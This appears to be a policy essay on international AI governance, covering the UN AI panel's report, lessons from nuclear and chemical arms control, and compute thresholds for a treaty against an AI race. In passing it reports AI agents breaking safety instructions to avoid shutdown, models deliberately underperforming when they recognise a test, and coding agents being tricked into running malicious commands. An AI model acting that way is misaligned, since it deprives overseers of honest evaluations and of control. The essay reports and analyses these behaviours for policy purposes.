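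| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills, data and reorganisation | Forecasts of the economy-wide effect differ by a factor of ten |
| Security, systems and environment | AI helps both attackers and defenders, and its use of energy and water is growing | Attackers tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | AI can persuade at scale and makes real evidence easier to deny | Additional training made a model up to 51% more persuasive |
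| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves few languages well, and people rely on chatbots for emotional support ahead of the safety evidence | A translation system turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia |
| Management and governance | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few come with measures of whether they work | Leading developers set their own risk thresholds, without external verification |

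Throughout the report, the panel returns to what it calls the evidence dilemma, a phrase from the Safety Report. Governments need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time the evidence is good enough, it may be too late to act.

The panel did not grade its evidence on a formal scale or use calibrated terms like the IPCC's, so a reader cannot tell whether "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" means a chance of one in three or one in a thousand. The findings also rest on very different kinds of evidence. One comes from a controlled experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice but worse than their classmates in a later test without it, whereas a tutor program that gave only hints largely avoided the harm. Another finding is that developers "reportedly"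 use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. The panel presents both as bullet points or boxes with a reference number, and readers have to judge how reliable each one is.

The panel lists seven subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include the effect of AI on jobs, whether governance instruments work, and how much AI helps private groups develop biological weapons. The page with this list is probably the most useful one for a negotiator, who would otherwise have to guess whether the experts consider a gap in the text important.

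The panel drafted its report in six weeks, and some mistakes remain. The executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter it summarises puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. The panel also lists an OECD "general purpose AI partnership", apparently a misreading of the initials of the Global Partnership on AI. Neither mistake affects a major finding, but the IPCC's glacier error was also a small part of a very long report. An outside reviewer given a week might well have caught both of the panel's mistakes.

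### What governments did with it in Geneva

Ressa had told reporters that prescribing would happen at the Global Dialogue, "where the states sit at the table". The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reported more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reported over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

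The panel presented its report, and governments gave statements on their own priorities. The discussions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights. IISD reported that Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities. The United States attended the meeting, although it had voted against the panel's members. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that the American representative, Katy Strickland, argued for policies that favour development and treat industry as a full partner, because companies often understand AI better than governments do.

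The formal result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which recorded "emerging areas of convergence" on subjects such as capacity, infrastructure and the protection of children. The scientists had left policy to the Dialogue, but the resolution gives it no procedure for endorsing the panel's findings or negotiating commitments based on them. The meeting could therefore discuss policy but not really do the prescribing that Ressa expected.

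The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, says the report will inform the second Dialogue in New York in May. The co-chairs of that Dialogue must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The same review may also decide whether the panel continues. If the 2027 report antagonises several large governments, it could therefore be the panel's last, although members' terms run until February 2029.

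### When developers hold the evidence

Unlike climate researchers, AI developers know things about their own systems that nobody else can check. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. The UN panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It concluded that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill without independent testing like that required for medicines and aircraft.

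The panel's box on the Mythos model, the most detailed security material in its report, illustrates the problem. It cites Anthropic's announcement for the programme that gave selected organisations access, and an article by Mozilla for the number of flaws found in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and was repairing the flaws, could at least confirm that they were real. But the panel could not run the model itself or find out what the two companies had left out.

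Access alone would not solve this, because some test results are becoming harder to trust. A model may have memorised the answers if the questions were in its training data. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and can then deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities. Examining a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty is one way to detect this underperformance, but outsiders can do that for a closed model only if its developer gives them much deeper access than customers get.

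Several measures could partly remedy this. Trusted testing organisations could get that access and publish what they find. Developers could release anonymised data on how people use their systems, although no common standard exists for doing this safely. Laws could require reports of serious incidents, as the EU plans for high-risk systems. The resolution gives the panel none of these powers, so it has to wait for governments to collect the evidence or persuade companies to provide it. The Safety Report's secretariat works inside an institute that tests frontier models, which may help the report's authors ask better questions. But they too can presumably publish only what developers allow to be made public.

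### Experts with ties to the industry

Many of the people who understand frontier AI best have worked for the companies that build it, invested in them or received research funding from them. A panel that excluded them all would be independent but have considerably less expertise. The ozone treaty's members faced the same choice and accepted industry experts on their technology panel.

The UN resolution takes a similar approach. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so after appointment. No more than two members may have the same affiliation. The resolution does not automatically exclude someone with a conflict. One of the Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud, a large provider of the computing that AI companies buy. Fudan University presents this experience as a strength, and it may well be one, but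 it also connects him to an industry whose concentration the panel assesses.

The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public, but not members' declarations. That seems backwards, or at least incomplete, because a reader of the chapter on market concentration has more reason to know about its authors' shareholdings than about the Spanish government's grant. Britain's delegate asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Adding a rule on when members must leave a discussion would take little extra work.

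### Disagreement about extreme risks

Experts disagree most about whether AI could escape human control or help someone kill very large numbers of people. Ressa said the United Nations panel's report was the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty scientists who have to agree do not settle on the most alarming claim.

This makes the report hard to dismiss as alarmism, but a government preparing for a disaster also needs to know how bad the risks could be. The panel agreed that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some have broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. Researchers who expect a catastrophe and those who consider one extremely unlikely can both endorse these statements, because neither includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

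The panel's mandate covers scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and its economics chapter shows how to report them. The chapter gives forecasts from the cautious to the extreme and notes that experts disagree mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, not how fast AI will advance. The panel could do the same for loss of control by asking its members and outside experts separately for their estimates, publishing the range, and explaining which assumption separates the low estimates from the high ones. Mastrandrea and colleagues gave the IPCC's authors similar advice. The numbers would be rough, and newspapers would quote the highest one, but a vague phrase would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

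### Whether the world needs two assessments

Keeping both panels could combine the legitimacy of a UN body with the speed of an independent one. The UN panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Their governments have more reason to trust a panel with members from Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis than to trust a British commission. The broader membership probably also influenced the content, since the panel gives much more space to neglected languages, rural health workers and small farms than a report on the risks of general-purpose AI would.

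The Safety Report is not clearly faster than the UN panel. The UN panel published less than five months after its appointment, whereas the first full Safety Report took about fourteen months from the Bletchley summit. The slow part at the UN was creating the panel, which took seventeen months from the Global Digital Compact to the vote on the members. The panel can evidently work as fast as the Safety Report if it accepts limited review. The Safety Report's real advantage is that its scope and procedure can change without a resolution, and its continuation does not depend on an Assembly vote. If the review in 2027 ends the UN panel or narrows its mandate, there will still be an international assessment of AI risk.

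The case against having two assessments is that they partly repeat each other. Bengio leads both. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian member of the UN panel, also contributed to the 2025 Safety Report. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims, including its warning about developers' goodwill. A minister who finds that warning in both could reasonably think the UN panel had confirmed it independently, when the panel was partly citing the Safety Report. The duplication also takes up the time of a limited number of experts. And where the reports word the same finding differently, governments can quote whichever version suits them.

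These objections support a division of labour more than a merger. The Safety Report could examine the technical evidence on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in depth. The UN panel could use that work as one input, state where it relies on it, and concentrate on questions that the smaller group has little reason to cover, such as how AI performs in poor countries. Having some members in common would then help the two groups coordinate. But at least one chapter of each report should go to reviewers who worked on neither, because the UN panel could otherwise repeat an error from the Safety Report.

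### Keeping up within a single year

An annual report on AI can go out of date before its successor appears. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out what to do without instructions, using unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September with the standard set-up it uses to compare models on equal terms. An annual assessment written that spring could correctly have told governments that AI almost completely failed this kind of task, and they would have relied on it until the following spring.

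One test does not measure everything, and systems may improve faster on a test that attracts attention than on ordinary work. But the UN panel cites a broader measure that suggests a similar problem. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 in a year, so a year-old estimate of this capability could be too low by a factor of three or more.

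Both groups use interim updates to reduce the gap. The Safety Report issued two between its first and second editions. The second update, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates to 25 November 2025, dealt only with technical safeguards and risk management. The UN panel may issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary, and plans some on the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. None of those subjects is the capabilities of the newest models, the part of the report that goes out of date fastest.

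It would make sense to publish the parts of an assessment on different schedules. A small team could update test scores and incident counts every month or two, with a short note on how each figure was obtained, without seeking consensus. The full panel could use its annual report for judgements that take longer to form and last longer, such as whether a type of safeguard works or why languages remain neglected. It could also name in advance the results that would trigger an early brief, such as a model passing a specified test of cyberattack skills. This would help the panel answer accusations that it had timed the brief for political reasons.

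However, quicker updates help only if their readers can act on them. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and the panel may brief the General Assembly at most twice a year. A warning published in August 2027, three months after the New York meeting, might get no response until the next meeting in 2028 unless national regulators or another international body had agreed to act sooner.

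## What makes arms control agreements hold

Two governments can end up in an arms race that neither wants. One builds weapons because it is afraid, and its neighbour, unsure of the reason, builds some too, leaving both poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Governments use arms control to try to escape it by agreeing to limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons, or the materials needed to make them. Some of these agreements have lasted for decades, while others failed within a year or were secretly violated on an enormous scale.

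### What a secret head start is worth

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race for a new weapon or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend a great deal without gaining on each other. A state that races secretly while the other holds back gets a head start worth 5, and the state it deceives gets 0.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
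| A holds back | 3 to A, 3 to B | 0 to A, 5 to B |
| A races | 5 to A, 0 to B | 1 to A, 1 to B |

If neither side can check on the other, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Now suppose that B detects cheating with probability p and then races too. If A cheats, it gets 1 when B detects it and 5 when B doesn't, for an average of p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. A gets 3 from restraint, so restraint is the better choice only if p exceeds 1/2. If the head start is worth 9 instead of 5, cheating yields an average of 9 − 8p, and p must exceed 3/4. Detection must therefore be more reliable when the gain from cheating is larger, which is discouraging for AI if Bremmer and Suleyman are right that Washington and Beijing both see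 a contest with one winner.

Fear can cause an arms race even when a head start isn't tempting. Suppose A only wants to be safe and values a head start at 2. It would prefer mutual restraint, but it would still race if it thought B was more likely than not to be racing already. Inspections that find no sign of B racing are therefore useful, because they give A a reason to hold back.

The model omits several factors, including how long a lead lasts and the risk of false alarms. If A could keep a lead worth 4 even after B noticed, cheating would yield 5 − p, which is more than the 3 from restraint even when detection is certain. If B wrongly accuses an honest A with probability f, and a race follows, restraint is worth only 3 − 2f, and p must exceed 1/2 + f/2. Real governments also don't know each other's payoffs, and more than two of them may be racing. But they deal with each other for decades,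 and a state caught cheating can lose many years of cooperation, which makes honesty more attractive than it would be in a single round.

### Five parts of a working agreement

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had most of the features that make cheating risky. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it was in force from February 2011 to February 2026.

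An arms control agreement needs to limit things that can be counted. Good Authority's *Good to know as New START expires what's next* lists New START's three limits for each country: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers, deployed or not, and 1,550 warheads on deployed weapons. Satellites can detect silos, submarines in port and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. The negotiators sometimes gave up accuracy to make counting easier. For example, they counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many.

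Declarations let each side know what to expect when it inspects the other. The two countries exchanged data twice a year on where their weapons were, gave each missile its own identifying number, and notified each other when they moved one. They sent more than 25,000 such notifications over the treaty's life, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Inspectors with a full list can prove a violation by finding one missile that is not on it, without having to show what anyone intended.

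Inspections then test the declarations. Each country could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile after they arrived and counted the objects under its nose cone. The hosts could cover these objects to hide their design. The inspectors saw only a small fraction of the arsenal, but the hosts could not know in advance which fraction.

The parties must also have time to respond to a violation. Under New START, a few dozen extra warheads would not have let the United States or Russia destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack, mainly because submarines at sea would have survived. Larger increases take time. Experts quoted in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* thought each country could deploy hundreds of warheads beyond the limit within a couple of years. The treaty's checks could therefore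 miss small violations for months without putting either side in much danger.

Finally, countries need a reason to stay in an agreement. Either the United States or Russia could leave New START on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The treaty depended on each country valuing the limits on the other's forces, and regular information about those forces, more than the freedom to expand its own.

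### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations and laboratories to make them. To plan these checks, called safeguards, the agency has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly its inspectors should notice the loss.

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in processing. Its "timeliness goal" is the period within which inspectors should detect that this amount is missing. That period depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

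| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The two targets determine how much work inspectors have to do. In a store with 100 sealed cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, a state that wants a significant quantity has to empty four. If inspectors measure n cans at random, their probability of missing all four is about (1 − n/100)⁴. Measuring 16 cans gives them a slightly better than even chance of finding an empty one, which is just enough to deter the state that values its head start at 5. Deterring a state that values it at 9 takes about 30 cans, and a 90 per cent chance of detection takes 44.

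The state could instead remove 80 grams from every can. No can would then be empty, so inspectors would need instruments accurate enough to detect a 4 per cent loss. They also have to visit often enough to meet the timeliness goal, since even a perfect annual inspection could come eleven months too late for separated plutonium.

The thresholds are disputed. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some specialists argue that a competent designer could use much less. More seriously, the calculation covers only the material a state has declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and the IAEA learned its extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol. States that accept it provide more information and let inspectors visit undeclared places and take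 environmental samples.

### Four agreements compared

Three other arms control agreements cover many more countries than the missile treaties. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention ban those weapons for all members.

| | US treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
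|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable object | Launchers, missiles, bombers and, later, warheads | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Weapons and tonnes of listed chemicals | None that separates a weapon from research |
| Declarations | Detailed data and notifications in the later treaties | All nuclear material in states without the bomb | Stockpiles and relevant chemical plants | Yearly forms that many members do not submit |
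| Inspection | Satellites, with visits to bases from 1988 | IAEA safeguards | Routine visits, plus challenge inspections on request | None |
| Time to respond | Months or years | One month to a year, by design | Longer for a military stockpile than for a single attack | Possibly very short, since cultures grow in days |
| Reason to stay in | Limits on a rival's forces and knowledge of them | Neighbours without bombs; civilian nuclear technology | Weapons of limited military use; trade in chemicals | Stigma, and doubt about the weapons' usefulness |

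The first missile agreement, SALT I in 1972, froze the number of launchers and relied on satellites for verification. On-site inspection began with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole category of missiles. START I followed in 1991 with deep cuts in long-range weapons. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told NPR that each side probably had about 12,000 nuclear weapons pointed at the other at the height of the Cold War. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections don't fully explain these reductions. Moscow accepted inspections only when Mikhail Gorbachev was already trying to improve relations, so good verification was partly a result of trust.

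The NPT treats countries unequally, including in its inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons submit all their nuclear material to safeguards, while the five with recognised arsenals volunteer some facilities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for these five, the IAEA could conclude for 2024 only that material in "selected facilities" had stayed in peaceful use or been properly withdrawn from safeguards. Most countries have nonetheless kept their commitments under the treaty.

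North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not allow full inspections until 1992. It declared that year that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty. The UN Security Council urged it to comply but imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

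Detection worked well here. Inspectors discovered the violation more than thirteen years before the test. But the other governments lacked a response that they were willing to carry out and that North Korea feared enough. In the two-state model, the other side responds to a violation by racing. South Korea and Japan instead chose to rely on American protection, which was probably wise, but it meant that North Korea never faced the punishment that makes honesty the better choice in the model.

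The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can work in a large civilian industry. Companies use phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, to make plastics. Members must declare any site that produces more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors can visit any site that produces more than 200 tonnes. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But the convention has not prevented all use of chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, long after the attacks.

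Biological weapons are harder to count. A few microbes can grow into a large stock, and a laboratory developing a vaccine may need the same organisms and equipment as one developing a weapon. The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators spent several years drafting inspection rules, but the United States rejected them in 2001, saying inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Both objections are plausible, but the convention still provides no way to detect another programme as large as the Soviet one.

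### New START after its last day

New START's inspections ended well before its limits did. Both governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, a step that Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon arms control official, considers illegal. Data exchanges stopped too, although Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes that both sides said they were still observing the numerical limits.

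American intelligence could still detect large changes, but not small ones. A US government report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. It also expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. President Trump's later claim that Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty is therefore fair regarding inspections but not regarding the numerical limits.

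In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American officials want a broader treaty that also covers Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador said that China would not join such negotiations at this stage and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first.

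What remains of New START is a conditional Russian promise, with no inspections to verify it. Reuters cites analysts who fear that each side will assume the worst about the other's plans and keep adding weapons, which would be another instance of the security dilemma. In October 2026 a Russian deputy foreign minister said that Moscow had no bilateral dialogue with Washington on strategic stability, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). The following month Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. Xi did leave out China's usual demand that the others cut first, but it is unclear whether the omission is significant.

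Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. In the last figures the United States and Russia exchanged, from September 2022, they had 659 and 540. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it loads every launcher. No country would have to destroy any weapons, and all three could be counted by satellite, which makes the proposal a good example of choosing what to count based on what the parties can already see. The pledge would not limit warheads, which a country can add to its existing missiles, and Lewis offers it mainly as a way to allow more time for talks.

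### The Baruch Plan and the problem of going first

All three countries in Lewis's proposal already have large arsenals, whereas in 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. That June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN under which an international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on controls. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

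Each position makes sense in the two-state model. If the Americans had destroyed their bombs before inspectors could search Soviet territory, p would have been close to zero. The Soviet Union had a secret weapons programme, so the United States would have risked the payoff of 0. If the Soviets had accepted inspectors first, they would have exposed their programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to build more even after dismantling them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among these, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, concerns about sovereignty and American domestic politics.

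This is only one case, and Stalin may have wanted the bomb on any terms. But later treaties ordered their concessions much better. START I spread its cuts over seven years and three phases, with inspections from the beginning, so neither country had to give up much before it could see the other doing the same. It also helped that neither had a decisive lead to surrender.

Boudreaux and colleagues similarly think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep others from getting the bomb. They do not expect a comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would be. If American officials believe they have a large and lasting lead, they are in roughly Baruch's position. They would want working checks before giving anything up, and China would suspect the checks were meant to preserve the lead.

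### How far the nuclear analogy fits AI

Defenders of the nuclear analogy mostly base their case on hardware. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which a few companies make and developers concentrate in large data centres. Sastry and colleagues, in Hatz's account, argue that this gives governments a physical input to control, much as they control plutonium and enriched uranium. Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear agreements, thinks that verifying AI agreements could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions in advance.

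The critics often direct their objections at proposals for an "IAEA for AI". They argue that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material and that AI changes faster than institutions can respond. They also note that private companies lead AI development, that nothing has produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that followed Hiroshima, and that the IAEA itself has had trouble enforcing its rules. Hatz also finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy, though they accept that there could be one in military AI.

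The monitoring objection is strong even if governments monitor only chips. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden data centre would lack one of the signs that can expose nuclear work. Uranium's enrichment level is also evidence of its intended use, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to no more than about 5 per cent, whereas weapons typically need about 90 per cent. The same AI chip can train a medical model or a system for attacking power grids, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, which is harder than counting them and risks exposing trade secrets.

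The amount of compute (the computing work used to train or run an AI system) that counts as significant would also shrink over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was forty years ago, but better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing, as the small open-source models that matched GPT-3 showed. A fixed threshold would therefore allow increasingly dangerous models every year, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering it. Each reduction would extend inspections to more companies and universities that had never expected them.

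A trained AI model resembles a pathogen more than a warhead, because anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this copying has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. The closest match among the four agreements is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have never agreed on how to inspect a small, reproducible object with legitimate uses. AI hardware looks more like the nuclear material covered by the NPT.

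Private ownership and civilian use do not necessarily prevent arms control. Private companies make most of the world's chemicals for peaceful purposes, and inspectors still visit their plants. But chemical companies lost little when governments banned nerve gas. AI companies would probably lose more from a similar ban, because a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software, can be hard to separate from a profitable one.

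Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where it does not hold, because it supplies theories of deterrence and stability, draws attention to past failures and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. The first two benefits seem real. To illustrate the first, Hatz describes how Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, in which each side avoids a nuclear attack because the other could retaliate. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state would hesitate to rush for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. The rivals would still have to notice the attempt in time, so the detection problem remains. The third benefit is more doubtful, since the Baruch Plan shows only that governments will discuss an extraordinary surrender of sovereignty, not that they will accept one.

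An AI agreement could also be easier to keep than a nuclear one, because a hastily built AI system could harm the state that built it, for example by escaping its makers' control, whereas a nuclear head start mostly endangered other countries. If governments took this risk seriously, a head start would be worth less to them. Lowering its value from 5 to 4 reduces the required chance of detection from 1/2 to 1/3, and at 3 or below cheating no longer benefits the state. But safety research could raise that value again. In a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz discusses, investment in safety can increase the overall danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

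## What an agreement against an AI race could limit and how it could be checked

An AI agreement's chances of success depend heavily on what it limits, because governments can detect cheating only if they can observe what is being limited. The agreement could restrict how armed forces use AI, the chips and data centres that developers need to build it, or the development of models above a certain level of capability.

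### Three things to limit

An agreement on military uses might ban autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Inspectors could count drones, but whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire usually depends on its software. Armed forces would have to show that software to a rival, which few would accept, and they could remove the approval step with an update after the inspectors left. The parties would mostly have to trust each other to comply until somebody used the weapons and left evidence.

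Physical inputs are easier to check because inspectors can count advanced chips and measure how much power a data centre draws. Chip manufacturers, cloud companies and governments with their own data centres would have to let inspectors in. A limit on inputs would miss small groups of chips, better algorithms and copies of finished models.

A limit on capability would address the danger most directly. Testers would record what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network without help, and developers would have to give them access to unreleased models. But tests can miss dangerous abilities, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, when a thief could already copy it.

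Most proposals therefore combine limits on inputs and capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so the threshold serves as a first filter, and models above it would face tests and other requirements. Arms control has a precedent for limiting activities that outsiders can detect. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

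### How much computing a model takes

To calculate the compute in a training run, multiply the number of chips by the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed it achieves in practice (its utilisation), and the time in seconds. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. If they run at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

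100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

A run of 10²⁴ operations over the same 90 days needs only about 320 chips.

The thresholds in existing proposals differ greatly. Scholefield and colleagues cite those proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds, one for monitoring and one for a ban. The chip counts below assume the same speed and utilisation as the example.

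| Training operations | Where the threshold appears | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | One, for about a month |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues (monitoring) | 3 or 4 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | About 32 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues (ban); Trager and colleagues | About 320 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; PauseAI | About 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked; a vetoed California bill | About 32,000 |

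The laws impose extra duties on developers whose training exceeds a threshold, whereas some of the treaty proposals would forbid training above a certain level. A ban at 10²⁴ would be strict, since existing models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, and Belfield estimates GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵.

Large runs are easier to detect because they need more money, equipment and electricity. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, 100,000 H100s would cost over $3 billion, and 320 would cost about $10 million. The 100,000 would also draw well over 100 megawatts, which requires a big building and a power supply that grid operators and analysts studying satellite images can notice. The 320 could fit in part of an ordinary commercial building.

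Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 320 in a little over five years, and 16 less than three years after that. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

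Authors disagree about which way thresholds should move. Belfield expects them to rise, so that they continue to cover only a few of the largest models, but the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite implies lowering them. Negotiators would have to decide whether they want to keep the burden on industry small, which favours raising thresholds, or to keep a particular danger out of reach, which favours lowering them. Miotti and Wasil propose a review at least once a year, while other researchers suggest one every couple of months. Even the Montreal Protocol's quick adjustments take about six months to bind its members, and in that time the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall by roughly 40 per cent.

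Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Some thresholds cover only a model's initial training, but developers can also improve a model with further training or by using more compute when it answers questions. Counting only the initial run would encourage them to shift compute to those later stages.

### Six ways to check

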